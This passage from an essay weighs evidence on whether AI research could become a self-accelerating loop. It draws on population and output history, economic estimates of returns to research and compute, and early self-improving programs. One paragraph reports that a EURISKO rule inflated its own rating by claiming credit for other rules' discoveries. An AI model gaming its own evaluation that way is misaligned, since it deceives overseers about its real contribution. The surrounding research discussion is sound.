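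Archaeology supports this explanation. According to *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, technology advanced extremely slowly for almost all of the 200,000 years that anatomically modern humans have existed. Farming, metalworking, writing and cities all appeared within the last 10,000 years. Some researchers argue that fully modern brains are only 40,000 years old, but even that leaves tens of thousands of years with very little progress. People with similar brains made stone tools and later spacecraft, so brains alone cannot account for the difference.

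Yudkowsky replies that both were necessary, because chimpanzees who could share their thoughts perfectly would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also doubts that humans are far past the threshold, because a person needs years to teach a skill that an AI could copy to thousands of other AIs at once. But he acknowledges that learning to accumulate knowledge at all may have brought a larger gain than doing it more efficiently ever could. His argument is a good reason not to assume that every important threshold is behind us, but it does not show that there are more ahead.

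Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different objection in a 2018 essay on how fast AI might take off. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, since finding food and winning allies helped them far more than a talent for science would. Once our ancestors began to benefit from making tools and teaching one another, selection could produce large, easy improvements that it had not favored before. AI developers, by contrast, are always looking for useful abilities, so they should miss fewer easy gains, and progress should be smoother. This is a good reason not to expect AI to repeat the leap from chimpanzees to humans, but it is weaker if developers have also neglected something important, such as the specific skills that AI research requires.

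Whichever explanation is right, our ancestors could not redesign their own brains. A cleverer *Homo erectus* might make better tools and raise more children, but the children's brains still came from mutation and selection. Evolution therefore lacked the step Good's argument depends on, in which an improved mind designs the next one. Evolution shows what a slow outside process achieved, and that process would have continued even if the minds it produced were bad at design.

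### Population growth as a feedback loop

For most of history, the human population grew through a feedback loop. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) models this loop with two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. Since everyone can use an invention once it exists, technology grows at a rate proportional to population. The second, from the economist Thomas Malthus, is that better technology feeds more people, and population grows until incomes return to their old level. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, so a population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. This is the case φ = 2 in the basic growth equation, which produces singular growth.

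Kremer's data go back a million years, and growth did speed up over most of that period.

| Period | Yearly growth of world population | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC | less than 0.00073% | more than 90,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.037% | about 1,900 years |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 0.073% | about 950 years |
| 1960s | 2.0% | about 34 years |

He found that the growth rate was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. When he estimated the exponent relating the growth rate to population, instead of assuming it was 1 (exact proportionality), he got values between about 0.9 and 1.4. There were long interruptions in this growth. The Black Death killed a third of Europe's people, and the Mongol conquests reduced China's population from 115 million to 86 million.

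He also compared regions that had lost contact with one another. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from the Old World. Larger regions started with more people and, as the model predicts, had generally developed better technology by about 1500. The people of Flinders Island had died out. This comparison matters because it does not rely on the shape of the world population curve, but it includes only five regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

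Kremer's loop increases the number of inventors without making any of them cleverer. It resembles the software loop in which a more efficient algorithm lets a laboratory run more AI researchers of the same ability. Both loops need technology to keep adding researchers, but in the human case technology stopped driving population growth.

### The forecast of infinity in 2026

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published an article by Heinz von Foerster, a cybernetics expert at the University of Illinois, and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They argued that crowding harms most animals because they compete for food, but that people can communicate and form coalitions. A larger human population might therefore be better at overcoming natural dangers and grow faster. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ:

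N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the population and t is the year. Because the exponent is almost 1, population is roughly inversely proportional to the time left before 2026.87, and each doubling takes about half of the remaining time. In the formula, population becomes infinite at 2026.87 (13 November 2026). The stated margin of error for this date is five and a half years.

The curve typically differed from the 24 estimates by about 7 per cent. Von Foerster's team calculated that the same method, applied to the population data available at the time, would have let Charlemagne predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The curve fitted well because the feedback was real, and Kremer's model later gave an economic reason for almost the same equation. His two assumptions imply an exponent of 1, very close to the curve's 0.99.

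In the next table, the forecasts come from von Foerster's equation and the actual figures from Kremer's data.

| Year | Forecast population | Actual population | Forecast yearly growth over the previous decade | Actual yearly growth over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
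| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.4% | 1.8% |

The population growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, within a few years of the article's publication, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). But population was already above the forecast curve, and in 1987 Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population fell below the curve only around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). By 2020 the equation gave more than 25 billion people, over three times the real number.

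The forecast therefore looked accurate for about thirty years after the acceleration had ended. Anyone who compared growth rates instead of population totals could have seen the problem by the 1980s. Early critics wrongly expected the forecast to fail quickly. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes Harold Dorn, who wrote in 1962 that it would set a record for how quickly events proved it unreliable.

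Growth slowed mainly because people had fewer children. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that medicine, hygiene and better food supplies had driven the earlier growth by keeping more children alive. As mortality fell, families became smaller, particularly where contraception and city life spread. The United Nations now expects world population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. Kremer shows how the loop itself could slow population growth, even without famine or a shortage of land. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, incomes rise, and at high incomes people choose to have fewer children. Technology keeps advancing, but it no longer produces proportionately more people.

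Von Foerster's team forecast that population would become infinite only if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years, and they recommended cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. SciTechDaily reports that the rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern considers whether the team's article was a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick, and notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never explained himself.

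Even with very large families, the population could not have followed von Foerster's curve to its final date. Demographers pointed out that a human population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, and the curve's doubling time falls below nine months about a year and a half before that date. This is a biological example of Ord's argument that growth can become infinite only if generation times shrink towards zero.

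The failure shows that a singular curve can fit two thousand years of data and have a plausible mechanism without being a safe guide to the next fifty years. It does not show that feedback loops fade quickly, since this one helped raise the population from about 4 million in 10,000 BC to 3 billion in 1960. We also have no reason to think AI would fail in the same way. People had smaller families as they grew richer, but a company with more money can buy more chips and run more AI researchers. An essay on SSC Podcast (2019) suggests that AI could in this way restore the link between wealth and the number of researchers. A similar failure is still possible, because the owners of the chips could decide to use them to serve customers instead of doing research.

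### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) interprets the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, with jumps in the growth rate between them. He fitted two million years of world output to three exponential "modes": hunting, farming and industry. In each mode, output multiplied by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than in the one before. On his later estimates, output doubled roughly every 220,000 years under hunting, every 900 under farming and every six under industry. He thought the pattern "weakly" suggested that another mode might begin within a century and double output in days.

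If growth accelerates smoothly, as in Kremer's account, people should be able to foresee an explosion, whereas if it comes in modes, as in Hanson's, the economy might look steady until shortly before the next jump. But Hanson has only two jumps to learn from, and no law requires each new mode to be a hundred times faster than the last. He found the second transition smoother than the first because industry complemented farming instead of replacing it.

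In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, added chance to the idea of smooth acceleration. In his model, random shocks to the economy influence later growth, so the model gives a range of possible dates for output reaching infinity rather than a single date. When he fitted it to world output since 10,000 BC, the median date was 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy may be unstable over long periods, not as a literal forecast. He also showed that the model could produce a collapse instead if growth used up natural resources. The world economy has not accelerated since the early 1970s, which counts against a simple version of the curve.

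The data are too sparse to decide between smooth acceleration and jumps. Kremer's series has only four dates before 5000 BC, and many curves can pass near four points. When he tested for a change at the industrial revolution, he found no clear break in 1800 using the full series, but could find one when he ended the data in 1960.

The studies are not fully independent either. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) points out that a standard source, by the economic historian Angus Maddison, draws heavily on a single 1978 atlas of population history for the period before 1500. Kremer relied on the same atlas. DeLong (1998) used Kremer's population figures to build the output series that Hanson then used. Hanson (2000) explains that DeLong filled gaps in the income record using the relationship between income and population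 growth from about 1850 to 1950. So part of the evidence that output accelerated is derived from the population data.

### Does science advance in a straight line?

In a 2017 essay arguing against an intelligence explosion, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, described science as a system that already improves itself, since discoveries lead to instruments and computers that help scientists make more discoveries. Yet he thought science advances at a roughly linear pace. He judged that physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, although the number of researchers was doubling every 15 to 20 years and computers were getting exponentially faster.

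Chollet argued that progress stays linear as the number of researchers grows, for several reasons. The founders of a field make the easiest discoveries. As the field grows, researchers find it harder to keep up with one another, because the number of possible pairs rises from 45 among ten people to 4,950 among a hundred. New researchers also have more to learn before they can contribute. He expected similar obstacles to hold back any self-improving AI. At his rate of growth, there would be 32 to 100 times as many researchers after a century, so if progress really is linear, a discovery of a given size would need that many times as much labour as it did at the start.

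The obvious problem is how to measure a discovery. Physics has no unit for measuring how much relativity added, so nobody can say whether later physics added as much. Where there is a natural unit, progress has not always been linear. The number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially for decades, although Bloom and colleagues agree with Chollet that sustaining that growth took ever more researchers.

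Economic data provide better support for linear progress. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) examined total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Across countries and periods, they found strong evidence that it rises by constant amounts rather than by the constant percentage that growth theory normally assumes, so its percentage growth rate gradually falls. They also found that professional forecasts fit this pattern better than the exponential one.

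But the size of the yearly gain can change. In an earlier version of the work, *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that it had increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. This resembles Hanson's sequence of modes, but with linear growth instead of exponential growth within each mode. Extending the earlier line past any of these dates would have underestimated growth, so even good evidence for linear progress does not show whether AI would increase the yearly gain again.

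Yudkowsky published a reply to Chollet in the same year. He broadly accepted Chollet's description of recent science but blamed human bureaucracies, and did not expect a single unified AI to have the same problem. He offered little evidence that bureaucracy was the cause. A stronger reply is that science is only partly a feedback loop. A discovery about distant galaxies does not create more astronomers. Governments, universities and companies decide how many researchers to pay, and each new researcher needs about twenty years of education and has no better a brain than earlier scientists had. AI could remove some of these limits, since developers can copy a trained system without training it again. But ideas would still get harder to find, which was Chollet's first point, and large groups of AIs might also duplicate work or struggle to coordinate.

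### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure the character of discoveries in a 2023 study in *Nature*. They examined 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents. A disruptive paper, in their sense, makes its predecessors less relevant, so later authors cite it without citing the earlier work it built on. Let *a* be the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, *b* the number that cite both it and its sources, and *c* the number that cite only its sources. Its score is then

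(a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)

If ten later papers cite only the new one, five cite both and five cite only its sources, the score is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. Scores range from −1 to 1. The study counted citations in the first five years after publication and found that the average score fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. This is close to Chollet's picture, in which a growing research effort produces a steady flow of breakthroughs.

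Other researchers doubt that the decline is real. Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that much of it comes from errors in the databases. If a database lists no references for a paper, *b* and *c* are zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Such gaps are more common in old records, so older papers look more disruptive than they were. Alexander Petersen and colleagues pointed out that reference lists have grown longer. An author who cites fifty papers is more likely than one who cites ten to include both a discovery and its sources. Park's team has replied that a decline remains after they allow for missing references.

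Even a real decline in the scores would be weak evidence about the pace of progress, and better evidence of how research is changing. A paper that makes an existing method ten times more accurate may be extremely useful but score low because researchers keep citing the original method. Much of the progress in AI has come from larger and better versions of earlier designs.

### The rise and fall of test scores

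Intelligence tests provide the only long record of measured human intelligence. Publishers set the average score at 100 and have to readjust their tests periodically, because people tend to do better than earlier generations did on the same questions. James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, documented this rise in many countries in the 1980s. The rise, now called the Flynn effect, was roughly three points a decade for much of the twentieth century.

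Flynn did not believe that the gains measured intelligence in the everyday sense. They add up to about 30 points over a century, so the average person in the early twentieth century would score around 70 today. If the gains did measure everyday intelligence, that person would have been near the usual threshold for intellectual disability, which is absurd. The largest gains were on abstract puzzles, with much smaller ones in arithmetic and vocabulary. Flynn attributed the gains mainly to modern schooling and work, which teach people to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases. Better nutrition and health may also have helped.

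Scores have since fallen in several countries, including Norway, Denmark and Finland. In 2018 Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg analysed the tests that young Norwegian men take for military service. Scores rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and fell among those born later. They found the same rise and fall when they compared brothers. This rules out less intelligent families having more children as the explanation and points to a change in the environment, though the comparison doesn't show which one.

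The Flynn effect could have been part of a feedback loop, since better-educated people can build a richer society, which can then provide better education. But IQ scores rose at a fairly steady pace and then stopped rising in some of the richest countries. That is evidence against rapid self-sustaining growth from schooling and health alone, but those methods have limits, because a country cannot repeat the gain once nearly all children are healthy and spend twelve years at school. Teachers could improve what children learned, but they could not enlarge a child's brain or copy what one brain had learned into another, whereas AI developers can already do the equivalent of both with their models.

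## How strong the feedback in AI research is estimated to be

None of these older records comes from a process that redesigned its own researchers, so economists have turned to software and AI research. To judge whether that research could accelerate on its own, they need to know how fast algorithms improve, how fast research effort grows, and how much a more capable AI adds to that effort. They have tolerable data on algorithms, patchy data on effort, and almost no data on AI's contribution.

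### Early estimates from software

*Estimating Idea Production*, by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024), compares ways of estimating the returns to research. The simplest, which gave returns of about 5 for computer chips, divides the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of the research. It produces a single number and gives no margin of error. More careful methods fit Jones's equation to data over time and also show which other values are plausible. They can separate λ, which reflects duplicated work, from β, which reflects how quickly ideas become harder to find, but only if the growth rate of research effort has changed over the period. If effort and technology have both grown at the same constant rate, a λ and β of 1 fit the data just as well as a λ and β of 0.5.

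Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the paper, notes that detailed records of software research over time are rare. Computer chess has them, and its estimated returns were a little below 1. The estimates for several other kinds of software were above 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude from this work that returns high enough for an explosion are possible, but the evidence is imperfect and mixed. All of it dates from a time when people did nearly all the research.

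### How quickly algorithms improve

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the standard estimate for language models. The researchers collected more than 200 test results from models released between 2012 and 2023, estimated how much of the improvement came from larger models and more training data, and attributed the rest to better algorithms. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is about a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

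This estimate covers only pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues list two later estimates that cover every stage of training: 3.5-fold a year from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) and tenfold from Ho (2026). They differ so much partly because nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power went into most models since 2024. An analyst who guesses too high will attribute to computing power some of the progress that came from better algorithms.

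In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson, Jayson Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a deeper problem. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 and measured how much computing power each one saved. Together these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. Adding other published innovations still left the total below a hundredfold, whereas the method of Ho and colleagues implied about 22,000-fold. Most of the missing gain came from replacing older networks, which read text one word at a time, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with computing power, so it hardly appears in small experiments.

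Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as pretraining progress of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over 11 years, those rates compound to about 86-fold and 24,000-fold. The difference matters because self-sustaining acceleration assumes a fixed supply of chips. If better algorithms help mainly when training runs grow, a laboratory that stops adding chips will gain much less from them than past progress suggests.

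An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues describes the extreme case, in which capability equals the computing power used in training multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and computing power. With 100 units of computing power, better algorithms raise capability until it reaches 10,000, and after that they add nothing until the laboratory buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a less discouraging explanation of the historical pattern, which is that developers expected ever larger training runs and so had little reason to look for algorithms that make the most of small ones. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would have a strong reason to look, as university researchers already do. No one knows how many such algorithms exist, since few people with large budgets have needed them.

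### Eth and Davidson on returns to software research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked what would happen once AI could do all AI research. They compared rates of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers. Software had probably improved faster than the workforce had grown, which puts the returns to research above 1. In their model, automated research with returns above 1 would keep accelerating and might produce far more advanced systems within months on the same chips.

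Using the number of researchers to represent research effort leaves out the computing power they use for experiments. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles, the returns are 1.6. Suppose computing power for experiments also grows 3.3-fold a year, roughly as fast as the world's stock of AI chips has grown. If it accounts for half of research effort, the returns fall to about 1.2, and if it accounts for four-fifths, they fall to 1. So the conclusion that returns exceed 1 depends on how much of past progress came from running more experiments.

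Eth and Davidson examined two obstacles in detail. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation could take months. They argued that algorithmic progress has made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If this continues, the same chips can run more experiments and finish training sooner. They expect both obstacles to slow progress but see plausible ways around them.

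### Whether researchers can replace computing power

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how serious the shortage of chips would be by estimating the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers. This elasticity is the percentage by which firms increase computing power per researcher when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power. If it is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and extra researchers can largely make up for missing chips by choosing and designing experiments better. If it is below 1, they are complements, and each is of limited use without more of the other.

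The threshold for an intelligence explosion depends heavily on whether chips and researchers are substitutes or complements in AI research. If they are substitutes, the condition is the same as in Jones's model, where the returns to research must exceed 1. If they are complements, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then accelerate indefinitely only if discoveries made later discoveries so much easier that a fixed human workforce could also cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

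Their data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each firm's computing power per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of computing power. The elasticity was 2.58 (standard error 0.34) in the basic version of the model. It was −0.10 (standard error 0.18) in the alternative version, which is based on how many experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

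If the two inputs start out equally important and automation raises the number of researchers a hundredfold, research effort rises about 35-fold with an elasticity of 2.58. With an elasticity of 0.5, it less than doubles no matter how many researchers are added, and with an elasticity of zero it does not rise at all.

Both versions start from the fact that computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers while firms spent a growing share of their budgets on it. If the input is computing power itself, firms bought so much more of it as its price fell that their total spending on it rose, as they would with a good substitute for labour. But the largest models grew faster than computing power became cheaper, so an experiment near their scale became more expensive. If the input is such experiments, firms spent a larger share on something whose price was rising, presumably because they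 could not do without it.

The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every firm used a third as much for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments at the same company that year took nine times as much computing power as final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, because the error would change only the regression's constant term. But the ratio may well have changed as models grew. The assumption is especially a problem for the alternative version, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every firm in every year. The staff figures also include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from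 job advertisements and similar sources.

The underlying disagreement is about whether small experiments can predict how large models will behave. Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to reduce the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms raise the effective size of the frontier model by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run stays the same. A laboratory could avoid this limit if its AI learned to extrapolate from smaller experiments than human researchers can. That may be difficult, because the most valuable innovation in Gundlach's study had much of its effect at large scale.

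More informative tests are possible. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Cunningham and colleagues' calibration

The most complete attempt to put numbers on the whole loop dates from September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and multiply three quantities:

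returns to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency growth

The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

They set the returns to research at about 1, because efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They estimated the last quantity, the effect of efficiency on ECI scores, from the relationship between models' scores and the computing power used to train them. This gives about 6.5, which means that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. They had almost no direct evidence for the middle quantity, the effect of ECI scores on research effort, so they calculated how large it would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself. This threshold is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

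A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points. At the threshold of 15 per cent per point, this raises research effort by about 1 per cent, and with returns of 1 the additional effort eventually produces another 1 per cent gain in efficiency. In the paper's example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching models made its research 15 per cent more productive.

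Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. Studies at that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, later reported that staff estimated a fourfold gain in their productivity. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9 per cent per point. The product of the three quantities is then about 0.56, so the loop falls short.

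For the loop to have reached the threshold over those 16 points, research effort would have had to rise around tenfold. But a loop below the threshold can still matter. With a product of 0.56, each 1 per cent gain eventually leads to a further 0.56 per cent, then 0.32 per cent and so on, so feedback more than doubles the effect of every improvement from outside the loop.

### How much the result depends on its inputs

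The threshold is inversely proportional to the returns to research. If effort had grown ninefold a year while efficiency tripled, the returns would be 0.5, and each ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 31 per cent instead of 15. The next table uses the other published estimates of algorithmic progress, with effort still growing threefold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Returns to research | Threshold per ECI point |
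|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, frontier models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the calibration) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the highest published estimate of algorithmic progress, the reported 9 per cent would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The conclusion that the loop is too weak holds under all the other estimates.

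The other inputs are just as uncertain.

| Input | Value | Basis and weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in researchers | 3-fold a year | Total staff at AI companies, many of whom do no research |
| Growth in computing power for experiments | 3-fold a year | Growth in the total stock of AI chips |
| Growth in computing power for AI researchers | Left out | No spending data, though OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in six months in the share of research computing power that it uses for internal coding |
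| ECI points per unit of efficiency growth | 6.5 | Assumes that better algorithms raise capability exactly as more computing power does, which Gundlach's results contradict |
| Productivity gain from AI | 4-fold | Estimates by Anthropic's own staff |

The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold. A gain in engineers' productivity also overstates the gain in research, since part of research is waiting for experiments. If the true figure were twofold, each point would add about 4 per cent and the product would fall to 0.28. The calculation also combines data on two models, since the staff were describing Mythos Preview and the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8.

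Another method, which doesn't use surveys, assumes that the contribution of AI researchers depends on how capable they are and how many of them a laboratory runs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, older estimates of the trade-off between training and running models imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies. They multiply this benefit by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers to get the effect on research as a whole. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, a laboratory would have to spend about half its budget on them at the top of the range, and even the whole budget would fall just short at the bottom. No laboratory has published the share it spends. The method also assumes that laboratories divide their budgets efficiently, and it combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

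In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill (also an author of the paper) call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. That seems right. The calibration identifies which numbers matter and suggests that the loop was too weak in 2025 and early 2026, but errors well within the range of published estimates could change that conclusion.

### The case for diminishing returns

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, a much larger gap than the one between 9 and 15 per cent. The budget method produces a gap of that size if laboratories spend about a tenth of their research budgets on running AI researchers. The disagreement may therefore depend largely on the actual share, which only the laboratories know.

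Naam expects progress to be incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology, but he argues that diminishing returns occur at several points in the loop. According to the summary in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the blog that published his essay, each increase in AI capability should speed up research by less than the one before. Faster progress would also take exponentially more computing power and money. Naam adds that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short parts of the research process, and that he sees no sign of overall progress accelerating.

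As with chips, the need for exponentially more resources does not prevent acceleration if AI can supply additional researchers faster than the requirements rise. Naam's stronger argument is that each increase in capability brings a smaller speed-up than the last. This concerns the middle quantity in the calibration, for which there is the least data. If he is right, the 9 per cent will fall as models improve.

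In a follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running more AI agents in parallel does not solve the problem. The experiments he reviews suggest that adding agents can solve many problems sooner but helps much less with solving harder ones, and that the gains may stop altogether. Models that predict an explosion assume far larger gains from additional agents. In Jones's equation, Naam's view would mean a low λ, or one that falls as the number of agents grows, which is close to Trammell's objection. Naam acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like. His evidence also comes from groups of today's agents, which may divide up work poorly for reasons that developers can fix.

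The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion from spending data. According to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more research money than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

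How quickly progress gets harder depends partly on the unit used to measure it. Each further point on the Epoch index requires about 17 per cent more effective computing power, so points would tend to become harder to gain even if algorithms were as easy to improve as ever. In Jones's model, automated research still accelerates as ideas get harder to find if β is below λ. Acceleration after automation therefore depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

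### Why the past response may be a poor guide

The strongest reply to the sceptics is that the effect of AI improvements on research is not constant. Cunningham and colleagues think it has been increasing. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since neither GPT-1 nor GPT-2 was of any real use to them.

An average over 16 points can hide such an increase. Suppose the first eight points raised research productivity by 25 per cent and the last eight multiplied it by 3.2, for a fourfold increase overall. Each early point would have added about 3 per cent and each later one about 16 per cent, so the loop would already be close to its threshold. This example relies on the doubtful fourfold figure, but it shows that the response today could be much stronger than a low average suggests.

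The response may also rise as AI takes over more research tasks. Under Thorstad's limit, the maximum speed-up rises from 2 to 2.5 when AI's share of tasks grows from 50 to 60 per cent, but from 5 to 10 when the share grows from 80 to 90 per cent. A response measured while people still do much of the work would therefore underestimate the response once they do less. The effect would fade if experiments became the scarce input, because the tasks left to people would no longer be what limited research.

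The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a more optimistic argument, which *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes. He compares AI research with mathematics, where in about three years models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to what he describes as solving a Millennium Prize problem. In his view, AI does best where it can check its answers and practise thousands of times, and AI research allows both. He calculates that an automated researcher that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops would do about 50 times as much work each week.

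Patel's comparison is a good reason not to assume that AI will remain a mediocre researcher for long, but it is less convincing about the pace of research once AI is good at it. Checking a proof takes little computing power, while checking whether a new training method works on a large model can take a great deal. Fifty times as much labour could speed up research enormously under Whitfill and Wu's basic estimate, but hardly at all under their alternative estimate. His argument about pace therefore depends on whether small experiments are enough.

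The elasticities could also fall. Agents may use up the easiest improvements, and high-quality data or computing power may become scarce. Cunningham and Whitfill consider these possibilities in their note for METR and do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which came after the calibration, as finding no strong diminishing returns so far.

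## What happens when AI systems are set to improve AI systems

Economists infer the strength of the feedback loop from staff numbers, budgets and test scores. Experiments can examine it more directly by giving an AI system the job of improving an AI system and measuring what it achieves. The system may make a one-time improvement to a product, such as by making a model cheaper to train, or it may become better at making improvements. Only the second kind of progress changes the shape of the curve, because it makes the next improvement easier.

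Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, calls this second kind "positive recursive gain". A system achieves it by helping to build a successor that needs less work to make the next improvement of similar size, or that gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. Suppose a system uses 1,000 hours of computing to make its successor 10 per cent cheaper to train. If the successor needs 1,100 hours to find the next 10 per cent, the product has improved but there is no recursive gain. There is a gain if it needs only 900 hours, and if the hours keep falling on the same chips, each improvement arrives sooner than the last. Sunehag counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if the gains continue over successive generations, a stricter definition than the usual broad one.

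### EURISKO

Around 1980, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to build a program at Stanford that could improve its own rules. His earlier program, AM, had explored elementary mathematics using a few hundred rules of thumb. It rediscovered prime numbers but slowed down once it reached concepts more complex than the ones its rules suited. Lenat therefore wrote EURISKO, which stored its rules in the same form as its other concepts, so that rules could revise rules.

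In 1981 Lenat's program EURISKO designed a fleet that won a national tournament of the space war game Traveller, and it won again the next year under changed rules. Lenat had reviewed and steered its work each morning, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit. One of the first rules EURISKO created soon got almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name as a discoverer whenever another rule found something valuable. Lenat had to protect part of the code so that the rules could not change it.

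Lenat and John Seely Brown explained in 1984 why progress had stalled. AM's concepts were short Lisp programs, and a small change to one often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics. Rules of thumb are longer programs, so similar changes nearly always produced nonsense. Lenat had designed a new language for EURISKO in which small changes to rules made sense again, so much of the program's power came from his choice of language. He concluded that a program must already know a great deal before it can learn much more, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky judged in 2008 that EURISKO's improvements had not led to enough further improvements. That fits Lenat's account, but Lenat published examples rather than round-by-round measurements, so nobody can plot how EURISKO's rate of improvement changed.

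### Agents that edit their own code

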